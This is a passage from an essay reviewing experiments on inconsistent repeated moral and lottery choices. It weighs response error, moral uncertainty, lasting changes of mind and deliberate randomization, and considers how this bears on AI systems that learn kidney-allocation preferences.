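The first two participants differ only in why they waver within a session, since one makes slips and the other is never completely sure. The model gives both an error rate of 10% because the design separates fast variation from slow variation. Anything that changes from one answer to the next goes into e, including sampled doubt, near-indifference and deliberate randomization. If a change lasts for a whole session, it goes into p, even if it is a bad mood.

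In the last row, memory biases the model's estimates in the other direction. Cha and colleagues mention that people may recognize an earlier question and try to be consistent with their previous answer. Here the participant's credence never changes, but the fitted values look like those of someone who switches between two true preferences and rarely makes errors. Moral questions may be especially prone to this problem, because a patient with an elderly dependent is easier to remember than a 42% chance of winning $23.80.

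If a person's answers flip much more often between sessions than within them, and memory does not explain the agreement within sessions, then independent slips from a single settled view cannot fully explain the pattern. An AI that treated the majority answer as the person's one real view would be ignoring the change between sessions. When answers flip equally often within and between sessions, the design cannot distinguish slips from steady doubt.

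### What could break the tie

The most obvious addition is a confidence rating after each answer, in which participants say how likely it is that the other patient has the stronger claim. Someone who misread a column should be about as sure of the mistaken answer as of their other answers. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that one patient has the stronger claim should report some doubt whichever patient they pick. Someone who thinks the two claims are nearly equal may also sound unsure, so the researcher would need to ask separately how much stronger the chosen patient's claim is. The ratings could be unreliable if people work out their confidence from the same one or two samples that produced the answer.

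Participants' reasons can expose some errors directly. A participant who chooses B "because of the dependent" has mixed up the patients, since only A has a dependent. A participant who describes both patients correctly but cites waiting time for one answer and years of life for the next is probably moving between moral considerations.

Researchers can also check for error by asking participants to reconcile their conflicting answers. Birnbaum and Bahra did something similar in the warm-up to their second experiment. When a student chose an obviously worse gamble, the experimenter asked for an explanation, and a student who did not spot the error had to reread the instructions and repeat the warm-up. The experimenter knew which answer was wrong, but nobody knows that for a contested choice about who should get a kidney. A researcher would have to ask the participant whether either of two conflicting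 answers from the same session was a slip, preferably after the last session so that the discussion could not affect later answers.

Researchers could also include easy questions, in which one patient has the stronger claim on every feature. Flips on these pairs mostly reflect inattention and misreading. Suppose the error rate is 2% on the easy pairs and 30% on the hard one. Mistaken button presses and lapses of attention could then explain little of the inconsistency on the hard pair. The rest could be either doubt or noise in a close comparison, and researchers would have to use the participant's ratings and reasons to tell which.

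### Has anyone tried this with moral judgments?

Published studies have applied the true-and-error model to choices between gambles, but apparently not to repeated moral judgments. The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues came close, but it asked each question only once in each of ten sessions. This gives a flip rate between sessions, but estimating the error rate e requires a pair of answers from the same session.

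The nearest work is *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which tested whether the moral preferences of 28 people were transitive. It used a different method to compare noise with uncertainty, placing limits on the probabilities of a person's choices. One model treated each person's answers as noisy reflections of a single transitive ranking. Another treated the preferences themselves as uncertain, but transitive at any given moment. All 28 people's choices were consistent with both models. A version of the noise model that allowed only low error rates did poorly, and a Bayesian comparison favored uncertain preferences.

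This is some evidence against treating inconsistent moral answers as small errors around a fixed ranking, but weaker evidence that the 28 people felt any doubt. "Uncertain" in that model means only that a person's ranking varies according to some set of probabilities. To find out how much of the variation lasts beyond a single sitting, a researcher would have to ask the moral questions twice per session, far enough apart that people could not repeat their answers from memory.

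## Experiments that repeat moral questions to the same person

Moral psychologists often use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by causing another person's death. In 2017 Helzer and colleagues asked people whether five such acts were morally appropriate, yes or no, and asked some of them the same questions again at least eight days later. Participants' average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which Helzer and colleagues interpreted as high consistency.

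In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) repeated the test with six dilemmas and a finer scale. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can push a switch that diverts poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient to get organs for five others. Participants rated each act in three waves, six to eight days apart, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labeled "Neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between waves to make the stories harder to recognize. After attention checks, the comparison of the first two waves included 288 people, 241 of whom completed the third.

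The average correlation between the first two waves was again 0.66, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings of each dilemma separately. Helzer and colleagues first averaged each person's answers over five dilemmas, which cancels some of the random variation, so single answers were probably less stable in their earlier experiment.

A correlation also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Between the first two waves, 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. The share that crossed ranged from 8% in the surgeon case to 20% in the gas case. About 11% more moved onto or off the midpoint. The 14% flip rate corresponds to an average response instability of roughly 8% to 14%.

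The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few. About 5% of participants reversed on three or more dilemmas, and 46% never reversed. With the same 14% chance of reversal for every rating, these figures would have been 4% and 40%.

Most reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points, when the smallest possible reversal, from 3 to 5, is two. Many of these people were not just choosing answers near the midpoint. Reversals about the surgeon were the rarest and the largest, averaging 4.55 points. Someone who strongly condemns killing a patient for organs one week and endorses it the next may have read the scale backwards.

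### Did people change their minds for good?

The third wave tested whether people had changed their minds for reasons. A reasoned change should usually last, but a person who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two waves had about five times the odds of reversing again between the second and third.

The pattern would be even stronger if each person answered independently each week, with a constant probability of saying yes. When the first two answers differed, the third would differ from the second half the time, whatever that probability was. With an overall flip rate of 14%, the third answer would differ from the second only 8% of the time when the first two agreed. The odds of a flip would then be about eleven times higher after a flip than after agreement. If all changes lasted, the ratio would be 1 or lower. The observed ratio of five suggests a lot of fluctuation and is compatible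 with some lasting change, but the comparison is rough because the fitted model also allows for differences between people and between dilemmas.

The direction of the changes gives a better estimate. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis on the same data, found that a one-point change in one interval went with an average change of 0.39 points in the opposite direction in the other, a slope of −0.39. The slope would be −0.5 if each person's view were fixed and only independent errors changed the answers, and zero if the changes were lasting and unrelated to one another. In a simple model that combines the two, lasting change accounts for 1 − 2 × 0.39 = 22% of the variance in week-to-week changes. The remaining 78% is temporary, and could be error, doubt or mood.

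Rehren also reanalyzed a panel of 127 people who had rated short moral statements, such as whether hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Depending on the type of statement, 13 to 20% of ratings crossed the midpoint over two and a half years, and 10 to 15% over the following year. For the sacrificial dilemmas, the rates were already 14% and 12% after about a week. The people and questions were different, but if slow changes of mind caused most reversals, we would expect far more of them after years than after a week.

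Participants' own reports also suggest that reconsideration played a small role. Nearly half had thought about or discussed the dilemmas outside the study, and 16% said this had changed their mind about at least one. This group accounted for about 19% of all reversals, little more than its share of the sample. Scores for open-minded thinking did not predict who reversed, and two other measures of reflectiveness had weak effects in opposite directions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong warn that people often misjudge why they changed an answer, so none of this rules out reasoned change. They also acknowledge that the reversals may be measurement error and that people's real-life judgments may be steadier. They did not ask how confident participants were, so their data cannot show whether the people who reversed had been in doubt.

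### Kidney choices over ten sessions

In their kidney experiments, Boerstler and colleagues asked each repeated question more often. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two, with the left-right position and row order shuffled each time. The analysis covers the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who gave at least 300 answers.

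The researchers chose three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be hard. On the easy pairs, stability was about 99% in both studies. On the hard pairs, it was 90 to 95% in Study One, though only one of those three pairs divided the participants, and 86 to 88% in Study Two.

People differed widely in ways the averages don't show. On the pair that our participant faced, 15 of about fifty people in Study Two never changed their answer, while four chose their favorite less than 60% of the time. Patient A received 53% of all the answers. If every participant had had a 53% chance of choosing Patient A at each showing, they would have chosen their favorite about 59% of the time on average over twenty showings, but the actual average was 86%. The nearly even total therefore came mostly from disagreement between people.

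In two of the three easy pairs, one patient was at least as well placed as the other on every feature, so a change of answer was almost certainly a careless mistake. If participants made such mistakes at the same rate on the hard pairs, this would account for at most about one percentage point of the 12 to 14% instability there.

Response times are also evidence against haste as the cause of the inconsistent answers. On each hard pair in Study Two, participants took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. Someone clicking through would have answered quickly, though distraction could also explain slow answers. The number of features to compare was not the main cause either, because one easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did, and answers to it were still 99% stable.

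After each choice in Study Two, a window named the patient about to receive the kidney and offered a button to go back. Participants used the button in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the hard pairs. Boerstler and colleagues treated the button as a measure of how often people saw their choice as a mistake. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, describe what appears to be the same survey but say that the button was meant to capture uncertainty or indifference.

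The first interpretation is more plausible. Someone who picked the wrong patient by accident has a good reason to go back, while someone who is torn would only face the same forced choice again. The low rate is therefore evidence that few of the changed answers were slips people could recognize at once, but we can infer little from it about doubt. Participants may also have clicked "Yes, continue" out of habit.

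Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often two models would pick the same patient across all possible pairs. Models of one person's different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73 to 75% for models of different people. As a benchmark, they simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to these simulated answers agreed 88 to 89% of the time, since sixty answers are too few to recover a rule exactly.

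The researchers concluded from the gap between 80% and 88% that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. But a person with fixed priorities who sometimes errs would also fall short of the benchmark, because the errors would make each session's model a little different. A fairer benchmark would add errors to the simulated answers at the rate each person showed on repeated pairs.

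The small gap between 80% and 73 to 75% may also understate how consistent each person is across sessions. The models used to compare different people were based on all of each person's sessions, so they had up to ten times as much data and less random variation than the single-session models.

### A larger study and its four groups

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions on kidney allocation, on average about 45 hours apart. Their results cover the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five, so the sample may overrepresent unusually conscientious people.

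Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven of the eight features favored one patient. In another two, each patient was better on two features and the rest were equal. In the last two, each patient was better on four features. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20%, and the two lopsided pairs were the most stable. These figures slightly understate instability compared with those from Study Two, because each person saw a pair only six to ten times and fewer repetitions make people look more stable.

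The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how well their models agreed across sessions.

| Answers | Session models | People | What the fitted models showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, with growing reliance on the most important one |
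| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same trend, starting from more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features in every session, with little trend |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The most features, with large shifts in their weights |

Keswani and colleagues suggest that these groups change their preferences in different ways, but errors alone could produce much of the contrast. Suppose someone cares only about waiting time and often clicks the wrong patient. A model fitted to sixty such answers will give some weight to irrelevant features, and those weights will differ from session to session. This person would seem to use many features and keep changing priorities. We would also expect the strong correlation of 0.65 between stable answers and stable models if errors affect both measures.

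In the group of 153, the shift in feature weights rose steeply over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. This trend is partly built into the measure, because the researchers defined the shift as a running total of the changes since the first session, which cannot fall.

Two other results are harder to explain as errors around fixed priorities. Models of a person's sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Models trained on one session also tended to predict later answers less accurately as the person answered more questions, most clearly in the group of 153. Errors at a constant rate would make both kinds of model inaccurate, but the inaccuracy would not grow with time. Some people's priorities therefore probably changed over the two weeks. An unusual first session could also contribute to these results, since the longest gaps always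 involve an early session.

Predictions were generally less accurate for unstable people. Compared with the group that was stable on both measures, the error rate in the group of 153 was 16 percentage points higher for a neural network trained on each person separately, and 5 points higher for a language model trained on everyone's answers together. The extra errors could come from the inconsistency itself. If someone gives the kidney to A seven times in ten, a model that always predicts A is wrong 30% of the time, and no model with only the two patients as input can do better on average. When Sheraz and colleagues gave their models a measure of answer stability as an extra input, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in either direction.

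### Does the link to difficulty rule out noise?

Both kidney studies found that people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is not just "random noise", because it is associated with the difficulty of the scenario, the number of features a person uses and the time they take. This is evidence against noise that affects every question equally, but not against the error in a random utility model.

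They used the pairs that did not repeat to estimate how much weight each person gave to every feature, then added up the weighted features to score each patient. A pair counts as difficult when the two patients' scores are close. The difference between the scores is the utility gap in the logistic model, which predicts that a person will give their less usual answer 2% of the time at a gap of 4, 12% at 2, 27% at 1, and 50% at zero. Someone with a settled ranking and purely random errors would therefore change their answer more often on difficult pairs. Such errors would also produce a positive correlation between stability and the gap, such as the 0.43 that Boerstler and colleagues found on hard pairs.

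The links with features and response time do not show whether inconsistent answers reflect noise or moral uncertainty. Errors can make a person appear to use more features than they do. People also often answer slowly in close comparisons of any kind, including judgments of length and brightness, which involve no moral doubt.

A person in doubt would also change their answers more often on difficult pairs. If the participant is 95% confident about one pair and 60% confident about another, and chooses each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it, their answers will change more often on the second pair. The estimated scores for the second pair will also be closer together, because the researchers inferred them from choices.

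The table compares the main findings with what four simple models predict.

| Finding | Constant lapses | Error added to a utility gap | Draws from a steady credence | Lasting changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs almost perfectly stable, hard pairs much less so | No | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| More changes when the fitted scores are closer | No | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Reversals often undone a week later | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
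| Session models agree less as days pass | No | No | No | Yes |

The findings rule out constant lapses as the main cause of the instability and suggest that lasting changes explain a small part of it. None of them separates error from steady doubt, because both predict the same result in every row. Near-indifference also fits, because it is error with a gap close to zero. Someone who deliberately mixed their answers on close pairs would also match the first three rows.

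Researchers could learn more from the existing data by fitting the true-and-error model to it. Study Two and the larger study both showed each repeated pair twice per session, as the model requires, but both papers pool the answers from all sessions.

Comparing pairs with the same gap but different amounts of conflict would also help. Suppose our participant slightly favors one patient in each of two pairs. In the first pair, the patients are nearly identical. In the second, one patient would gain ten more years of life, but the other has a dependent and has waited longer, and these considerations nearly balance. If the inconsistency comes from error of a constant size, answers to both pairs should be equally unstable. If the participant's moral priorities vary from day to day, answers to the second pair should be much less stable, because a small change in the weight of ten life-years affects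 that pair far more. However, people may also make larger errors when they have more to weigh, which would produce the same result.

### When an irrelevant detail moves the answer

Some changes in answers that seem random may be caused by something the researchers varied without tracking its effect. The kidney experiments shuffled the rows and sides at each showing. If a participant gives extra weight to whichever feature is at the top, their answers will change with the shuffle, and those changes will look like noise in the totals.

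Moral judgments depend on how questions are presented. For example, when people judge two dilemmas in a row, their ratings can depend on which comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that effects of order and wording were no smaller among professional philosophers, even those with expertise on the issues. But these experiments usually give different versions to different people, so they can't show how many individuals would change their answer. If 60% approve of an act under one wording and 50% under another, the wording might change the answers of only 10% of people, or it might change the answers of 50%, with 30% switching in one direction and 20% in the other.

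Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) raised this objection in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and gave each participant different versions of the same cases. They studied four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested whether adding a clearly inferior option can change a person's choice between two others. They adapted an experiment on gambles, where a person might choose between a 40% chance of $25 and a 30% chance of $33. A third option, the decoy, is clearly worse than one of the two, such as a 40% chance of $22. In a matching question, the decoy is clearly worse than the other gamble. The ethical version replaced the gambles with rescue plans after a natural disaster, keeping the same probabilities and values. People's choices shifted toward whichever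 plan was clearly better than the decoy, in nearly the same pattern as for gambles. Later experiments found the effect, to varying degrees, in dilemmas with non-numerical features.

The evidence for this is that choices shift toward the plan the decoy is meant to favor. A count of reversals would not be enough, because someone who picks the first plan 70% of the time regardless of the decoy will follow the decoy in both questions 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and go against it in both equally often. Neither independent errors around fixed utilities nor draws from a steady credence would produce the shift. It is a more systematic error, and collecting more answers to the same version of a question would not average it out.

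*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 people, that changed the format of the question. When people judged each act separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many others as worse than indirectly killing one person to save a few. The order reversed when they judged the two acts together. This also happened when the same people used both formats, and other reversals appeared when people moved between rating, choosing and matching tasks.

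A person with one settled view could show the first of these reversals. The number of people saved is hard to weigh without a comparison, so it may have more influence when both acts are shown together. Landy and colleagues see the results as support for the view that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments on the spot to suit the task. In that case, people may have no view that is independent of the question format, and neither answer is a response error. A developer who asked people to rate options one at a time instead of comparing them side by side could get the opposite ranking from the same people, and each ranking might look stable if the questions were repeated in the same format.

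## Choice experiments on deliberate randomization and close calls

Most explanations of a changed answer assume that the person did not plan to change it. Economists have tested this assumption by telling people that they will face the same question several times in a row. Someone who then gives two different answers within a few seconds has not forgotten the first one and has had little time to reconsider.

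Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, ran such an experiment with 80 students in Los Angeles. The students chose between lotteries that each paid one of four equally likely amounts. In one question, the first lottery paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94, with 20 tokens to the dollar. This was one of four "hard" questions, which had no obvious winner. In three "easy" questions, one lottery was clearly better. In the remaining three, one lottery dominated the other, meaning it gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more.

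In the first part, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning. Later, the experimenters announced that seven of the questions would each appear three times in a row. Each student received the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so nobody could gain by spreading risk across rounds.

| Students who varied their answers to at least one question | Far apart, no warning | In a row, with warning |
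|---|---|---|
| Dominated questions | 6% | 0% |
| Easy questions | 3% | 6% |
| Hard questions | 90% | 70% |
| All questions | 90% | 71% |

The 71% covers everyone who varied at least once. On any one hard question, 33 to 48% of students varied their answers when the repetitions came in a row. A student who varies over three answers must split them two to one, so two of the three possible pairs of answers differ. The average flip rate on hard questions was therefore about 27% when the repetitions came in a row, compared with 31% when they were far apart, so most of the inconsistency remained despite the announcement.

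Most of the students (61%) varied their answers in both parts of the experiment, including the part where the repetitions came in a row. Variation caused only by misreading a lottery or feeling differently later in the session should have stopped there, as it did for 23% of the students. The students also weren't working out a new answer each time. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median response took 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds after that, about as fast as for the dominated question, where students only had to move the mouse.

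Agranov and Ortoleva also asked the students why they had varied their answers in the second set. Two assistants classified the replies and agreed on 52 of the students who had varied. Of these, 41 said they had done it on purpose, six said they had changed their minds, one was indifferent, none reported a mistake, and four denied varying or gave no reason. Most of the 41 mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try."

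The true-and-error model would misclassify these students, since a planned A, A, B would raise its estimated error rate.

The evidence does not fully rule out error. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model would fit if it drew new noise for every answer, even to a question the person had just seen. The announcement may also have suggested to students that the experimenters wanted variety, and people can invent reasons afterwards for what they did without thinking. But 29% of the students also paid a token at least once to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries. People who maximize expected utility, given their tastes at that moment, should never pay for this, because the toss can't be better than the lottery they currently prefer.

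### Mixing as a hedge

Since only one round counted, a student who answered A twice and B once had the same chances of getting A or B as someone who tossed a weighted coin. Under expected utility theory, the value of this mixture lies between the values of A and B, so a person who strictly prefers the mixture to both does not follow the theory.

In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) modeled the choices of someone who randomizes deliberately. In one version of their theory, a cautious person has several ways of valuing money and judges each prospect by whichever is least favorable to it. This person may prefer a random mixture of two options to either one, because each option can do badly under a different way of valuing money, while the mixture does not do very badly under any of them.

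The same reasoning can apply to moral views. Suppose our participant scores the patients under two views and judges each course of action by the lower of its two scores. Patient C gets a middling score under both.

| Course of action | Score if dependents and waiting time decide | Score if years of life decide | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney to A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidney to B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
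| Kidney to C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even chance for A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With all three patients available, this participant splits the choices evenly between A and B and never picks C. If B is unavailable, giving A any chance lowers the score on the second view below 4, so the participant always picks C and A's share falls from 50% to zero.

In a random utility model, removing patient B cannot lower patient A's share of choices, because if A is the best of three patients on half of all days, A is still the best on those days after B is removed. Economists call this property regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, in their model, anyone who randomizes on purpose, and not just to break ties, must violate regularity in at least some choices. Removing B can lower A's share because A and B are useful to a hedger only as a pair.

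A violation alone would not prove that someone is hedging. Experimenters have often found violations after adding a clearly inferior decoy. The hedging model cannot explain these cases, because the best mixture never includes a dominated option, so adding one should change nothing. The decoy effect in the rescue dilemmas of Hao and Lewis therefore needs another explanation. A better test would be to remove one of two complementary options and see whether people choose the other less often.

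Hedging of this kind is deliberate, but it can still express doubt, because a participant with a single settled view of the kidney case has nothing to hedge against. If an AI learned that the seven As and three Bs were intentional, it could rule out response error, but it would still have to find out whether the participant gave them because of moral uncertainty.

### Are the hard questions simply close?

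Alós-Ferrer and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that most inconsistency arises because people waver when the options are close in value. They point out that the expected values of the two lotteries differed by 15 to about 60 tokens in the easy questions and by no more than 7.25 in the hard ones. Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility explained little once they took the hard and easy labels into account. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the labels already captured the effect, because no questions had differences between those two ranges.

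In an experiment in Zurich, 103 students chose between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs four times, with the repetitions spread out. The researchers estimated each student's utilities from 20 other pairs, to avoid measuring closeness and inconsistency with the same answers. Students tended to choose more consistently on pairs with larger utility gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 across the 37 pairs.

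In the second part, the students could choose a mixture of the two lotteries directly. For each pair, they chose an urn with four balls, and the share of balls for each lottery set the chance of receiving it. A student who wanted a 75% chance of lottery A could choose an urn with three A balls. If the same student had been trying to create this mixture in the first part, we would expect them to have chosen A in three of the four repeated choices.

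Students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. Their earlier choices matched the urn exactly in only 15% of those cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that the students' inconsistency in the first part was not an attempt to produce the mixtures they wanted.

An exact match is hard to achieve, because someone who wants 75% and picks at random with those odds will get exactly three As out of four only 42% of the time. If every student had randomized independently with the odds of the urn they later chose, about 41% of cases would have matched, but only 15% did. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had given the same answer all four times, whereas independent randomizing would produce this in about 25%. The students did not know that the questions would be repeated, so they may have had no chance to carry out a plan. That would explain why they failed to match the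 urn, but it would also mean that a plan did not cause their inconsistency.

When students had been inconsistent on a pair, they later chose a mixed urn for it 51% of the time, compared with 19% when they had been consistent. A desire to mix could explain the difference, but so could closeness, since the students also chose more mixed urns when the utilities were close. The other half of the inconsistent cases are harder to attribute to a desire to mix, because the students picked a pure option when a mixture was free.

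Two online experiments support the view that people seldom want to randomize. In the first, 225 people could let a free coin toss decide, and did so in 4.7% of choices. The rate was 5.5% when the researchers halved all payoffs to bring the options closer together. In the second, 221 people used a free coin in 12% of choices and a coin that cost between 10 and 50 pence in 4.5%. Three-quarters of the participants never paid for a coin. When the same people saw pairs of options four times without a coin, they chose inconsistently on 32% of the pairs. The rates are not directly comparable, since a person has four opportunities to be inconsistent on a pair, but choosing the coin was clearly much rarer.

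Closeness in expected utility cannot be the whole explanation either. In one question, students in Zurich chose between a lottery that always paid 103 tokens and one that always paid 98. The gap was smaller than in several hard questions, yet only 4 of the 103 students ever wavered. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concede that this is a problem for the usual random utility models, which add noise to each option's value. A model with random tastes explains the result better, because nobody prefers 98 to 103 whatever their attitude to risk. The easy kidney pairs, in which one patient is at least as well placed on every feature, resemble this case.

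The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that the result from questions repeated in a row is convincing evidence that some people like to randomize when the opportunity is obvious. They object to interpreting ordinary inconsistency as deliberate randomization when the repeated questions are spread out without warning. The kidney experiments spread out their repetitions, so the better default explanation for inconsistency there is that the choices were close. That explanation leaves open whether an answer to a close moral question varies because of noise or because of doubt.

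### What mouse movements add

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the Los Angeles experiment with 49 students and recorded their mouse movements. The two lotteries appeared in opposite upper corners of the screen, and the students had to start moving the mouse up from the bottom before they had decided. A path that bends toward the lottery the student didn't choose suggests that the student was still considering it.

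In this group, 84% of the students varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart, and 65% did when they came in a row. When the repetitions were far apart, the paths were as curved the third time as the first, as if the students faced the conflict afresh each time. When they came in a row, the first path was the most curved and the later ones were much straighter, which fits the idea that students settled on a plan and then carried it out.

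Adamo and Coricelli go further and argue that most students also varied deliberately when the repetitions were far apart. They separate out 12 students who had changed their answers on dominated questions. These students' paths were more curved and erratic when they changed an answer, which looks like error. The other 37 students moved in much the same way whether they changed an answer or kept it.

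This last finding is weak evidence of a plan, because a student who drew each answer from a steady credence would feel the same conflict every time and could also move the same way whichever option came out. Students whose answers to a given hard question varied more when it was repeated in a row did not vary noticeably more on it when the repetitions were far apart. Agranov and Ortoleva had found such a link and treated it as a sign of a common cause. Adamo and Coricelli also found that a simple model of noisy choice fit better than a simple model of deliberate coin tossing, though they consider the comparison inconclusive.

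### Giving each patient a chance

Fairness becomes a possible motive for randomizing when the choice affects other people, as in allocating a kidney, rather than only the chooser, as in a personal gamble. The economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, because she cares that each child has a chance. If she cared only about who got the treat, the toss could not be better than both outcomes.

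Several experiments have found that people mix between options when their choices affect others. In a short follow-up, Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 students three times in a row to divide money with two strangers. One option gave each person $13. The other gave the student $17, one stranger $27 and the other stranger $1. Twenty-four of the students (42%) varied their answers. In another experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, people could keep 7.50 euros and leave another person nothing, give each of them 5 euros, or choose a lottery between the two. About a third chose the lottery.

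The economist Alvaro Sandroni and his colleagues compared choices that affected someone else with similar choices that did not. Many people preferred to randomize when someone else was affected, whether or not that person knew about the choice, but there was little sign of this when no one else was affected. This suggests that experiments with private gambles could underestimate how much people deliberately randomize on moral questions. However, the people dividing money had a stake in the result, so some may have been compromising between generosity and self-interest, a conflict that someone choosing between two kidney patients does not have.

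People may also randomize to avoid responsibility. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, propose that a person who expects to regret a bad choice may prefer a random device, which they can blame instead of themselves. They studied applicants to German universities, who had to submit several rankings of the same universities without knowing which would count. About 14% submitted contradictory rankings that strategy could not explain. At least a fifth of these applicants ended up at a university they liked less than one they could have attended. In the published version, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) add a survey of applicants confirming that the random choices were intentional.

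The applicants were making choices about their own futures, and the students in the accompanying classroom experiments were choosing shopping vouchers for themselves. In one experiment, 28% of students reversed their choice when they made it twice. In another, students took an openly random option 53% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues see the gap between these figures as evidence against a link between inconsistency and wanting to randomize. But if 53% of people mentally tossed a fair coin for each answer, half of them would get the same result twice, and only about 26% would reverse. The gap is therefore compatible with a link but does not establish one.

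If our participant chose B three times to give B a fair chance, those choices were neither errors nor signs of doubt. An AI that learned only the majority answer would give every such kidney to A, leaving patients like B with no chance, which is the result the participant was trying to avoid.

This interpretation requires the participant to see the repeated questions as parts of one lottery. Someone who treats each showing as a separate case, with new patients, may think it unfair to decide identical cases differently. Someone who does not expect the question to return cannot plan a split over ten answers, although they could still choose at random each time. Researchers could look for planning by counting how often each participant chooses A. A participant who answers independently each time, with a 70% chance of choosing A, will choose it exactly seven times out of ten only 27% of the time.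 One who deliberately reserves three kidneys in ten for B should choose A exactly seven times much more reliably across repeated sets of ten.

### People resist tossing a coin for a life

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) shows why offering participants an explicit lottery could be a misleading test of whether they want to randomize. Keren and Teigen gave 152 people a case in which two patients needed the same kidney. Half judged the arguments, and 53% of them found the two sides equally strong. The other half chose what to do, and only 26% of them chose to toss a coin.

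The gap was wider in a case where a hospital had one free intensive care unit for two people injured in a car crash, a woman of 69 and a man of 32 who had caused the accident. Here 59% found the arguments equally strong, but only 17% thought a coin toss was the most appropriate way to decide. When Keren and Teigen asked other people about fairness instead, 36% chose the coin.

Keren and Teigen suggest that people expect reasons for important decisions and want someone to be accountable for them. They also distinguish indifference, where the choice hardly matters, from what the philosopher Jon Elster called indeterminacy, where the choice matters a lot but the arguments balance. A participant facing indeterminacy may refuse to flip a coin and keep looking for a reason. If a different reason persuades them each time, their answers will look like coin tosses to anyone who sees only the totals.

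A participant who refuses to toss a coin may still lack a settled preference, and may not object to the mixture their answers produce. But the refusal gives an AI a reason not to copy the 70/30 split in those answers by drawing lots between real patients. The participant might endorse each of the ten decisions and still find drawing lots unacceptable.

Closeness probably affects kidney allocation choices as it does choices between gambles, since answers to kidney questions also vary mostly when the patients' estimated scores are close. The rates of deliberate mixing found with gambles probably do not carry over, because in a gamble the chooser bears the risk, the amounts are known, and nobody objects to a coin toss between two small prizes. Kidney questions are also usually hypothetical, so a participant who mixes answers gives up nothing. Researchers could measure the rate directly by showing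 participants a hard choice between two kidney patients three times in a row, telling them beforehand that it will repeat, and asking for their reasons afterwards.

### Ties, incomparable options and second thoughts

An exact tie is an unlikely explanation for so much randomizing, because the slightest improvement to one option would break it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed and varied the value of the other. Participants wanted to randomize over a range of values, whereas someone with precise preferences and no taste for randomizing would do so at one value at most.

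Incomplete preferences would produce such a range, because a small improvement to one option need not make a person prefer it to the other. But someone who was hedging would also randomize over a range, and so would someone with an imprecise sense of the options' values. Agranov and Ortoleva accept imprecision as a possible explanation.

In an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2024), as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report it, participants could pay a small amount to choose a lottery themselves or let a computer pick one for free, and 78% let the computer pick at least once. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that people lacked a clear preference. However, the way they constructed the questions pushed the options toward a tie, and a person with a complete but weak preference would also let the computer pick to save the money.

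Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite further evidence of incomplete preferences, including work by Nielsen and Rigotti. They object that incompleteness alone does not predict their main result, that answers vary more as the options get closer. It would predict this only if people also found close options harder to compare. That is plausible for lotteries, which differ only in amounts of money. But two patients can be hard to compare because their claims rest on different kinds of consideration, and a large improvement on one side may not make them easier to compare.

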